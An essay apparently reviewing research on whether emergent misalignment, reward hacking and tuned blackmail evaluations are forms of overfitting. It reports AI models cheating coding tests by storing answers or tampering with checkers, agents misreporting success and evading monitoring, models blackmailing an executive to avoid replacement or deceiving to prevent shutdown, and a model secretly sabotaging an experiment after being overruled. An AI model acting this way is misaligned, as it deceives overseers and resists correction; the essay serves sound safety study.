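In textbook overfitting, the solution that fits the training data better does worse on new data. In emergent misalignment, the general solution, which makes the model misbehave well beyond the training topic, also fits the narrow training data better than a solution confined to that topic. Comparing the loss of both solutions on held-out examples of the same kind of bad advice would settle whether this is overfitting. If the general solution has lower loss there too, the misaligned model has generalised better in the strict statistical sense, and a developer who selected models by held-out loss would choose the one that misbehaves broadly.

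Overtraining would also be a less natural description if the general solution had a lower loss. If training always moves the model towards the general solution, early stopping works only because the move takes time, and a developer who wants the last few per cent of performance on the task has a reason to keep training. Betley and colleagues saw roughly this in their Qwen model.

### Readable traces of the fine-tuning data

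*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most explicit appeal to overfitting. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. Minder and colleagues fed the first few words of random web pages to a model before and after narrow fine-tuning, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The average difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the web pages were unrelated to it. When they added a scaled-up copy of the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model replied with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

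They tested 33 fine-tuned models, six of which were emergently misaligned. An AI investigator with access to these traces identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with ten times as many questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are "a form of overfitting". The fine-tuning examples all share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject whatever the input. To test this, they took models they had trained to believe false facts, for example about baking cakes, and removed the trace by replacing that component of the activations with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents, so the trace had been useful there. On unrelated web text, it lowered the loss in two of three models, so the trace had been making those two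 models' predictions worse.

This does measure overfitting, but in the broad sense, because it compares the fine-tuning documents with text from a different source. A constant reminder of cake baking should help just as much with a held-out document about cakes as with a training document, so it needn't produce a generalisation gap on the fine-tuning distribution. The experiment also used the false-fact models, so it applies to emergent misalignment only by analogy.

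Mixing in unrelated web text sharply weakened the traces, even at one unrelated document for every ten in the fine-tuning set, although some models then learned the false facts less well. Using fewer fine-tuning documents also weakened the traces, whereas in the farmer's example, fewer plots would have made the overfitting worse. A fault that shrinks with less data from the same source does not look like textbook overfitting, though fewer documents probably also meant less training.

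Mixing has a similar effect on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues cite a study in which broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the examples were insecure code. In the review file, they put the threshold for bad medical advice at 25%.

### How far the misbehaviour spreads

Broad misbehaviour can mean that a model has become generally malicious, or that it keeps bringing up the subject of its training where it is irrelevant. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* separates these cases. A model trained on risky financial advice might give more of it when a user asks about money, as it was trained to do. It might also recommend a risky investment when a user asks "What is your wish?", which the post classes as overfitting. The post uses the term "emergent misalignment" only when the model shows, for example, hostility to humans on all sorts of subjects.

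The post tested the distinction by telling the judge model what the fine-tuning data contained and asking it to count only general misalignment. This lowered the measured rates. Models trained on ordinary finance and fiction datasets showed only traces of general misalignment, and only on certain types of question.

The boundary is not always clear. One model, trained on answers in capital letters, told a user who was taking Xanax for depression to increase the dose to 30 mg. The capitals came from the training data, but the dangerous advice has no obvious source there. Another model, trained on customer-service conversations, wrongly reassured a user about putting a metal rod into an electrical outlet, which the post attributes to a small model's limited knowledge.

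Jan Betley replied in the comments that the judge in the original experiment already had an instruction to set aside irrelevant code, the most common intrusion for a model trained on code. Betley added that intrusions matter most when comparing rates of misalignment between models, since one model may seem more misaligned only because its training subject intrudes more often. A few clearly misaligned answers unrelated to the training data are enough to show that emergent misalignment exists at all.

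Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, replaced the categories with a measure of distance. They ran 822 user requests through each model before its fine-tuning and recorded the activations at a middle layer. If a is the vector of activations for one request and c is the average vector for the training requests, the distance is

1 − cos(a, c),

where cos(a, c) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. After fine-tuning, a judge scored how evil the model's answers were. The nearer a request was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning it was −0.07.

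Single answers are harder to predict than the correlation of −0.73 suggests. Li and colleagues sorted the requests by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes much of the noise. They also report the layer with the strongest correlation, but the pattern appears across many layers, so that choice is unlikely to have produced it.

The format of the training data mattered as well as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote datasets in a different format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into computer code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found that the format of the answer mattered too, as their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in Python code.

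Li and colleagues regard all this as expected generalisation and reject the idea that the model has switched to an evil persona. For comparison, they instructed ordinary models to be evil. Those models gave even more evil answers on average, but distance from the training data did not predict which answers would be evil (average correlation −0.08).

They also dispute a claim by Soligo and colleagues that models fine-tuned on different bad datasets end up with the same internal direction for general misalignment. In one model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%. If the direction were shared, removing it should have lowered the rate. There may therefore be several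 general solutions, depending on the training data.

In these results, the misbehaviour stays partly tied to the subject and format of the training data and declines gradually with distance from it. We would expect the same of any learned behaviour, good or bad, so the decline doesn't show that the model learned accidents of its sample. Someone who uses "overfitted" broadly could still claim the results as support, because the misbehaviour depends partly on the training data.

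### Response length

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for a more superficial cause. They fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice did not raise it again, which at first suggested that emergent misalignment is easy to cure.

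They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the apparently rapid reversal mostly disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They conclude that both the misalignment and its reversal are very sensitive to surface features of the data.

Strictly speaking, length is a shortcut or a confound here. It sounds like overfitting because the length of the answers is an accident of how somebody wrote the dataset, but a held-out sample of the safe answers would also have been long, so a model that responded to length would pass a held-out test. The result matters more for claims about curing emergent misalignment than for the original finding, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Length can't easily explain why insecure code caused misalignment only when users had not asked for it, since the code in the answers was the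 same in both cases.

### Measurements that could decide

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by recording held-out loss on the narrow task during a single training run, at the same checkpoints where they test the model on unrelated questions. They could also compare one pass over all 5,400 examples with two passes over half of them. Both take the same number of steps, but the second gives the model more opportunity to memorise.

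| Explanation | Held-out loss as broad misbehaviour grows | Two passes over half the data instead of one over all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook overfitting | Rises | More misbehaviour |
| Overtraining | Has nearly stopped falling | About the same |
| A general solution that fits better | Still falls | About the same |

For the first test, Betley and colleagues tracked how models performed on unseen coding tasks, as did Schreiber and Goldstein, and neither study found that performance fell as misalignment grew. That counts against textbook overfitting. Betley and colleagues came close to the second test when they added further passes over the data and saw no increase in misalignment, though their longer runs also had more steps. The choice between the other two explanations remains open, and the answer may differ between models. Researchers would need to record coding behaviour as well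 as loss, because one can worsen while the other improves, as happened with InstructGPT.

Held-out loss would not give a useful warning of misalignment in any of these cases. Schreiber and Goldstein note that validation loss tracks performance on the task and does not capture a loss of alignment. A developer who fine-tunes a model on narrow data would therefore have to test it on unrelated questions at each checkpoint. The results of Li and colleagues suggest including some that resemble the training data, because misbehaviour is likely to be most frequent on those.

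## Code that passes the tests by cheating

The models in the insecure-code experiment learned from bad answers that researchers had prepared. A coding model can also pick up bad habits from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it when its program passes a set of automatic tests. Some programs pass without doing the job. NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as training that converges on unintended solutions because they bring a high reward, and these programs fit that description. People also call these programs overfitted to the tests, but only some of them are.

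### Patches that fit their tests

Software engineering researchers defined this kind of overfitting precisely before language models wrote much code. Many automatic repair tools take a faulty program and a set of tests, try many small changes, and keep one that makes every test pass. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, call such a patch overfitted if it passes all the tests the tool used but fails some independent ones. They treat the tool's tests as training data and the independent tests as held-out data.

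The study used 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a beginners' course. Each program had two sets of tests: the instructor wrote one from the assignment description, and software generated most of the other by analysing a correct solution. Two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, each made 62,240 repair attempts using the instructor's tests. GenProg found a patch that passed every test it was using in 25.9% of its attempts, and TrpAutoRepair did so in 31.1%. For both tools, the median patch passed only 75.0% of the generated tests.

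This is close to overfitting in the statistical sense, because the share of tests passed fell from 100% on the tests that the tool had used to 75% on tests that it had not. The textbook remedy of using more data also worked. When a tool used more of the instructor's tests, its patches passed more of the generated tests.

But the two sets of tests came from different sources, so on the strict view some of the fall may be distribution shift. When Smith and colleagues swapped the roles of the two sets, patches built with the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests had done on the generated ones. Swapping random halves of a single collection should make little difference, so this result gives some reason to suspect a shift.

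The 75% also doesn't show whether a patch improved the program, because the unrepaired program may have passed more tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were more likely to break working behavior than to fix a fault. The students' own corrections overfitted about as much as the tools' patches, even though the students had never seen the instructor's tests and knew only how many they had passed. Hiding the tests is therefore not enough to prevent overfitting if the results still guide the work.

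### Three ways to pass five tests

Suppose a developer tests a sorting function on five lists of ten different numbers. A program can pass all five tests by storing the right answers and returning any other list unchanged. A new random list of ten numbers has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of already being in order, so the program scores practically zero on hidden tests. The gap between its scores on the five tests and the hidden tests is about as large as possible, as it was for the spam filter that memorised its user's messages. If a model wrote the program while being rewarded for passing the five tests, this is also reward hacking.

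Suppose the tests check only that the output is in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list passes all five tests and every hidden test of the same kind. A third program might tamper with the checker so that it always reports success, which would also work on hidden tests if the same checker ran them.

| Program | Five visible tests | Hidden tests of the same kind | New lists sorted correctly |
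|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | 5 of 5 | About 0% | About 0% |
| Empty list | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Interference with the checker | 5 of 5 | 100% | 0% |
| Honest sorting | 5 of 5 | 100% | 100% |

The top three programs all count as reward hacking, but only the one with stored answers is overfitted in the strict sense, and comparing visible and hidden scores would expose only that one. More test lists would defeat the stored answers. To catch the empty list, the developer has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input. To stop the interference, the developer has to run the checker somewhere the program can't reach.

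A program can also overfit without any cheating. For example, a student may misunderstand a case that no test covers and hand in a program that passes every test but fails on that case.

### When the measure itself is wrong

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the term over-optimisation for faults like the empty list. Unlike an overfitted model, an over-optimised one does get better at what the developers measure, but "the metric itself was never quite right". For example, a chatbot may learn to give long, confident answers that score well without being more helpful. Testing it on new questions with the same scoring would not reveal the problem, because such answers would score well there too.

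The same chapter describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) that blurs this distinction. They split a set of people's preferences between answers in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. One reward model supplied the reward for training a chatbot, while the other only scored the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer carried over to the second's.

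The textbook presents this as over-optimisation, yet it is also a gap between training and test scores, since both halves of the preferences came from the same source. The two descriptions are compatible. Let A be the chatbot's average score from the reward model used in training, B its average score from the other reward model, and U the real value of its answers to users, all on the same scale. Then

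A − U = (A − B) + (B − U).

The difference A − B estimates how far the chatbot has exploited accidental patterns in one half of the preferences. It never trained against the other reward model, so there is no particular reason for that model's own accidental patterns to raise the chatbot's score. The difference B − U is the error that both reward models share, perhaps because people in both halves liked confident answers.

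If A is 3.0, B is 2.2 and U is 1.5, the training score is too high by 1.5, of which 0.8 is overfitting and 0.7 comes from measuring the wrong thing. Collecting more preferences from the same people would reduce the overfitting but not the error from measuring the wrong thing. Two reward models that agree can therefore both be wrong. The textbook lists overfitting in the reward model as one of several causes of over-optimisation, so showing one of these faults does not rule out the other.

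The sorting programs are the extreme cases. A is the score on visible tests, B is the score on hidden tests, and U is the share of new lists sorted correctly. The program that stores answers has its whole error in A − B, while the program that returns an empty list has its whole error in B − U.

### Whether cheating carries over to new tasks

In these cases, a single program may be overfitted. People who say that a *model* is overfitted because it cheats are talking about what training did to the model that writes the programs, whose training examples are coding tasks. A model that had memorised the answers to the tests in those tasks would gain nothing from them on a new task, but one that had learned a general way of getting past tests would cheat on new tasks too, and might earn just as much reward on them. If it did, it would have no generalisation gap, even if every program it wrote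 was overfitted.

The forum post *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* describes models fine-tuned on examples of cheating that did little harm. Successful cheating on tasks where cheating did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. After fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight, successful cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Memorized answers can't explain these increases, because the models were tested on different tasks from those used in training. But all the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models may have learned a habit that depends on that structure.

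In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov used only reinforcement learning to train two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on coding tasks more varied than those in earlier experiments. The models could pass the tasks by cheating but were left to discover how. Earlier experiments had generally offered one to three tricks that always worked, so a model could use them without paying attention to the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov varied how their tasks checked answers to prevent this. In one large group of tasks, both models still found a trick that worked on every task, but it did not become their usual method.

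The trained models tried to cheat much more often than the original ones on several held-out tests, including a game against a strong chess program. On one new task, a model found ways to cheat that the researchers had not expected, which memorising tests can't explain.

But the models cheated much more on software tasks than on others, and they missed some opportunities that the researchers thought were obvious. They often stopped after trying their first idea. Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive to maximise reward would have increased cheating fairly evenly wherever a model could game the score. Their best guess is that the models learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them. They accept that longer or more varied training might have produced a more general tendency, and that the models may have been poor at searching for weaknesses.

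Such a toolkit is a shortcut, like running right in CoinRun, and becomes less useful as the tasks change. Someone who uses "overfitting" broadly could say that the models' cheating was overfitted to software. That would be good news, because bad behavior tied to software tasks is less likely to appear elsewhere.

### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Learning to cheat might also change how a model behaves when there is no test to pass. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such an effect in November 2025. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute, and they describe its design in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In one version, the researchers trained a model on invented documents about ways to cheat, then used reinforcement learning on coding tasks where those methods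 worked. In another, they described the methods in the prompt. Anthropic used coding tasks from its real training of commercial models.

Six evaluations measured misaligned behaviour, such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious people. Misalignment rose on all six at about the point in training when the model began to cheat successfully in more than 2% of its attempts. Preventing the cheating was one of the measures that reduced the wider misbehaviour.

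Another approach was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which researchers call inoculation prompting. This change of wording should not have mattered if the model had only been memorising tricks. Similarly, training on insecure code caused no broad misbehaviour when users had asked for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that training on human feedback removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested only casual chats would have missed it.

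Golechha and colleagues trained four open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, on tasks that offered three ways to cheat. The models learned to cheat in most set-ups, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. One of the most misaligned models had an average misalignment rate of 12.8% over six evaluations. Its rate was 65% on the evaluation that tested whether it would frame a colleague, and averaged 2.4% on the other five. In two of the four models, the invented documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, so cheating did not cause all of it.

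Yudelson and Ivanov used no such documents and found almost no wider misalignment, with rates of around 1% on the questions from the insecure-code experiment and close to zero on Anthropic's six evaluations. They tried to provoke it by adding a prompt, partway through training, that called cheating terrible and forbade it. The models cheated less for a while, then went back to cheating, but still showed no broader change. Both models did become broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad examples.

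The invented documents may be part of the explanation, if they taught the other models to associate cheating with bad character. But both Anthropic and the UK institute also saw some misalignment in runs where only the prompt described the cheating.

The two groups also disagree about how memorisation would affect misalignment. In some runs at the UK institute, the model's written reasoning worked towards an honest solution, and the model then cheated without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues suspect that the cheating in those runs was more memorised and therefore led to less misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov raise the possibility that memorisation leads to more misalignment, because most earlier experiments that found broad misalignment had used tricks simple enough to memorise. Both are guesses, and a more direct test would be to train copies of one model for the same number of steps,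 some with a few tricks available and some with many.

Published results may also exaggerate how common the effect is. One reader replied to Yudelson and Ivanov that, as far as the reader knew, several other attempts to produce misalignment this way had failed and gone unpublished.

### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. In December 2026 it covered 20 models and 25 scenarios. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The table combines rates from the tracker's home page with others that the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg reported.

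| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, so the high rates are unlikely to come from memorising these particular tasks. To show that a model's cheating was overfitted, someone would have to compare these rates with the rates on tasks from the model's own training, which outsiders rarely have. Gray Swan's explanation describes a learned shortcut. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan says cheating is often a habit from training, where satisfying the check earned the reward even when the model skipped the work.

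A low rate of cheating on one set of tasks may not hold on others. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks in which an agent could skip a check or tamper with the scoring. According to Rogero's summary of the results, models that behave well on standard tasks may start cheating on harder versions. In 72% of the cheating episodes, the model's written reasoning included an explicit justification, often treating the exploit as a legitimate way to solve the problem.

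Some cheating produces correct code. Rogero cites a review in which Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of programming problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successes, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. A correct copied solution will pass both visible and hidden tests, so the mistake is to use either score to measure the model's skill.

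Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. In around 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in around 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete. The agents were not necessarily being scored automatically in these sessions, so "reward hacking" is less clearly the right name. We would expect this behaviour if habits from graded training tasks persisted in daily use, but showing that training caused it would require running the same requests through a copy of the model from before its reinforcement learning.

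## Tuned blackmail scenarios and tuned safety scores

Two sets of results from Anthropic raise the suspicion that people, rather than a training algorithm, did the overfitting. Critics say the company's researchers rewrote a test until AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. Later models almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but Anthropic had trained some of them on similar situations.

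### The best of many noisy results

Suppose a researcher writes 20 versions of a prompt and runs each one 50 times. The model has a 10% chance of misbehaving on each run, whichever version is used. By chance, one version might produce two bad answers and another eight. The highest count among the 20 will be a little over nine on average, so a researcher who reports only that version's result will report a rate of about 18.5%, nearly double the true one. A new set of 50 runs of the same version would give an estimate of around 10%.

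This is adaptive overfitting, in which somebody chooses a prompt, a model or a test by its results, then cites the same results as evidence about it. If the noise is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the best score among k equally good candidates will exceed their true value by at most σ√(2 ln k) on average. Going from 20 to 2,000 candidates raises this limit by only 60%. The number of runs matters more, because quadrupling the runs per candidate halves σ.

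Machine-learning researchers had reason to worry about this because they had spent years choosing models by their scores on the same few public test sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Ben Recht, the critic of textbook theories of overfitting, and his colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR10. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR10. But the models that did best on the old images generally did best on the new ones, and each point gained on the old test went with a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had only been picking models that happened to suit the old images, the gains should have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder, a small distribution shift.

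The formula also suggests that luck had little to do with the fall. With 50,000 test images and a true accuracy of 75%, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good models would gain only about 0.6 of a point. (People who adjust a model step by step can in principle do more damage than people who pick from a fixed list.)

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) similarly found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. It compared scores on the public leaderboard, which competitors could check repeatedly, with scores on a second test set that counted only at the end. The competitor who fell from second place to below the organisers' baseline was therefore apparently an exception.

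These findings are only partly reassuring about safety tests. A safety test may have 20 or 100 runs instead of thousands of examples, and the experimenter can change the test as well as the model.

### The blackmail experiment

*Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic in June 2025, describes tests of 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that handled email at a fictional company. In the main version, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) gave Alex the goal of serving American interests. The emails showed that the company was abandoning that goal and would replace Alex the same day with a system that had different goals. They also showed that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

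The researchers deliberately left Alex only two options: accepting replacement or using the affair to blackmail Kyle. The emails implied that other employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him.

A second version kept the threat of replacement but gave Alex no goal, and the new system had the same priorities as the old one. In a third, Alex faced no threat but could leak defence blueprints to a rival company that shared its goal. These are the percentages of runs in which each model misbehaved, out of 100 runs per version:

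| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking, goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 | 99 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
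| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 | 88 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 | 19 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

When the researchers removed both the threat and the conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak occurred in a single run of Llama 4 Maverick. Knowing about the affair was therefore not enough to cause blackmail.

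### Hundreds of revisions

The researchers repeatedly revised the prompts in these scenarios to make two models, Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4, more likely to misbehave, but nobody trained the models on the scenarios. Aengus Lynch, one of the researchers, described "iterating hundreds of prompts" in a post that the blogger thezvi quoted in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked the study in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. His main charge was that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a headline-grabbing result. He added that blackmail was "really the only logical result" of the scenario, and that the AI was following instructions rather than scheming.

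Luck can't explain the high rates. If 200 versions of the prompt each had a true blackmail rate of 10%, and the researchers ran each version 100 times, the highest measured rate would average about 19%, far below the 96% for Claude Opus 4. The revisions must have made the scenario more likely to provoke blackmail, and rerunning the final prompts on the same models should produce similar rates.

The prompts might still have relied on quirks of the two Claude models used to tune them. Testing the prompts on other models is like testing a statistical model on held-out examples. In the main version, those two Claude models blackmailed in 91.5% of runs on average. The five other Claude models averaged 58%, as did the nine models from other developers. The gap of more than 30 points suggests that the prompts were fitted to the two models to some degree, though those two may simply have been more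 prone to blackmail. But most of the effect carried over to the other models, and it was no stronger in the other Claude models than in those from other developers.

Lynch was surprised that the prompts worked on other developers' models "with zero modification", and thezvi considers this strong evidence that the blackmail isn't a weird edge case. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, blackmailing nobody until a small addition to the prompt raised its rate to 12%. The other 14 models are also not independent tests, because developers train their models on similar text in similar ways. A prompt could work on all of them by triggering a shared tendency, such as continuing a dramatic story in the expected way.

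The critics mostly did not use the word "overfitted". Sacks used neither that word nor "contrived" in his quoted remarks. Fortune (2025) called an earlier report of the blackmail test "highly contrived". Anthropic used "extremely contrived" for a more drastic scenario in which the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. If "overfitted" applies here, it applies to the prompt, which the experimenters fitted to the behaviour of two models. This differs from prompt overfitting in agents that developers had trained on a single wording.

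### Real but unrepresentative

A prompt can produce the same behavior on fresh runs and on new models and still be unlike any prompt that models receive in use. If an engineer tries 200 loads on a beam until one cracks it, the beam has a real weakness, and another beam of the same design will probably crack under the same load. But testing more beams won't show whether traffic on the bridge will ever produce that load.

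Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. The company writes that real deployments usually offer more options, and that its prompts put many important facts side by side. The models may have been inclined to use all of these facts, as readers expect the details in a story to matter. Anthropic had found no misaligned behaviour of this kind in real deployments, and Sacks said that a year later there were still no examples.

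How much the tuning matters depends on the claim. A long search for a failure doesn't weaken the claim that today's safety training can fail to prevent blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment* mostly makes this claim, and the post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the work on similar grounds. But the 96% blackmail rate is not an estimate of how often an AI that faces replacement will blackmail someone, because the researchers chose the situation for its high rate. Estimating that would require a sample of the situations in which companies actually replace their AI systems.

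The experiment also offers some evidence on Sacks's separate objection about instructions. When the researchers added an explicit rule against using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 37% of runs, down from 96% without the rule. When they assigned the models no goal, GPT-4.1 stopped blackmailing, as Sacks's explanation would predict, but Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs.

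Another small addition had an even larger effect. The researchers told Claude Opus 4 that it could be in either an evaluation or a real deployment, and asked it to work out which before acting. In 500 runs, the model said the situation was real 21.4% of the time, and blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. It said it was in an evaluation 64.8% of the time, and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. Even if it had blackmailed in all the remaining runs, where it took no position, the overall rate would have been below 30%, compared with at least 86% without the addition.

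Anthropic suggests that more realistic scenarios might therefore produce more misbehaviour, but warns that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Because every run used the same prompt, a model that was already reasoning towards blackmail may also have been more likely to call the situation real as a result.

### One line of the system prompt

The system prompt also told the models to consider what their situation meant for their ability to keep pursuing their goals. Wyatt Walls, a critic on social media, reported a test suggesting that the models' self-preserving behaviour depended on this line. Others thought the line practically invited the behaviour. Lynch replied that the behaviour persisted without it.

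Experiments by nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, suggest that both sides were partly right. Nostalgebraist had called the research "deeply, offensively unserious" before rewriting the scenario to be more realistic. In the new version, the company was moving one product feature from Claude Opus 4 to OpenAI's o3 model, the timetable was less rushed, and the employees behaved more professionally. Nostalgebraist ran three variants ten times each, one of which left out the affair.

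Only one of the 30 runs contained blackmail. The same model had resorted to blackmail in 86% of runs in the closest version of Anthropic's scenario, which had a threat but no goal conflict. Only about half of the new runs ended with the model accepting the change without trying to subvert it. In others, it told employees about the affair or invented technical reasons to call the change unsafe. Nostalgebraist could imagine a real company sending the model something similar, and so found this more alarming than the original results.

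Nostalgebraist then deleted the disputed line from one variant, and the model no longer showed any sign of self-preservation in any of ten runs. If the true rate were still one half, this would happen about one time in a thousand. Deleting the line from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail. The line was apparently essential in the milder scenario, while the original had enough other pressure to produce blackmail without it.

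These small experiments separate two claims that the headline rate had combined. Blackmail depended heavily on the details that Anthropic had tuned. Some resistance to replacement remained after a critic thoroughly rewrote the scenario, but it disappeared when one innocuous-looking sentence was removed. Companies that deploy agents write such sentences all the time, so the result is a reason to test many system prompts, but it doesn't show how often real ones contain a similar trigger.

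Nostalgebraist's main objection was that Anthropic had not explained what real situation would lead a model to receive text like this and then do harm. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who also replied to Belrose and Pope, answered that the company wants Claude to avoid such acts even in unrealistic settings, and that the scenarios show its training had not achieved this. By that standard, it doesn't matter how the researchers found the prompt. But judging the risk in ordinary use still requires knowing what real situations could lead to such harm.

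### New scenarios in 2026

Researchers have since tested models in other situations. Fortune (2026) reports that a team from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI agent. All seven acted deceptively to prevent the shutdown.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe new scenarios that they again developed by searching for failures. In one scenario, the model works as a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment on a model's ability to report on itself, but its superior has overruled it. In one run of this scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced the experiment's data with zeros, let the experiment finish, and reported success.

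Lynch and colleagues ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and used another model to classify the outcomes. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 runs and hid it in 11 of them. The other 11 models interfered openly in 80 of their 220 runs, for instance by pausing the job and telling the team. They hid their interference in one run.

Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Open interference also appeared in every other model, much as blackmail had in most models in 2025, but hidden sabotage occurred almost entirely in Gemini 3.1 Pro. That model may be unusually prone to hidden sabotage, or the scenario's details may happen to suit it. Claude Opus 4.5 never hid its interference, although the researchers had also tuned the scenario against it, which is some evidence for the first explanation. They advise against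 ranking models by these figures, because a low rate can mean only that they had not found the version that would work on that model. Tuning the scenario to each model separately, with equal effort, would make the comparison fairer.

### Training on near-copies of the test

Developers can also fit a model to the safety tests by training it on situations that resemble them. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the model's system card, the safety report published at its release, it took deceptive actions in two of about 52,000 prompts from an expanded version of the blackmail suite. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, had consistently crossed ethical lines.

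*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that examined how much of this improvement would carry over to other situations. The researchers further trained Claude Sonnet 4 and measured its average rate of misconduct on three "honeypots", staged situations that tempt a model to do wrong. One was the blackmail scenario. In another, the model could sabotage a rival AI's research, and in the third it could frame somebody for a crime.

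Their first training set, with about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, reduced the misconduct rate from 22% to only 15%. The researchers then generated new answers under extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the misconduct would be wrong, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. A training set almost three times as large lowered it to about 1%.

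The 3% comes from the best of eight sets of extra instructions, so luck probably lowered it a little, as with the best of 20 prompts. But a fall from 15% to 3% is large, and the further fall with more data suggests that most of the first one was real.

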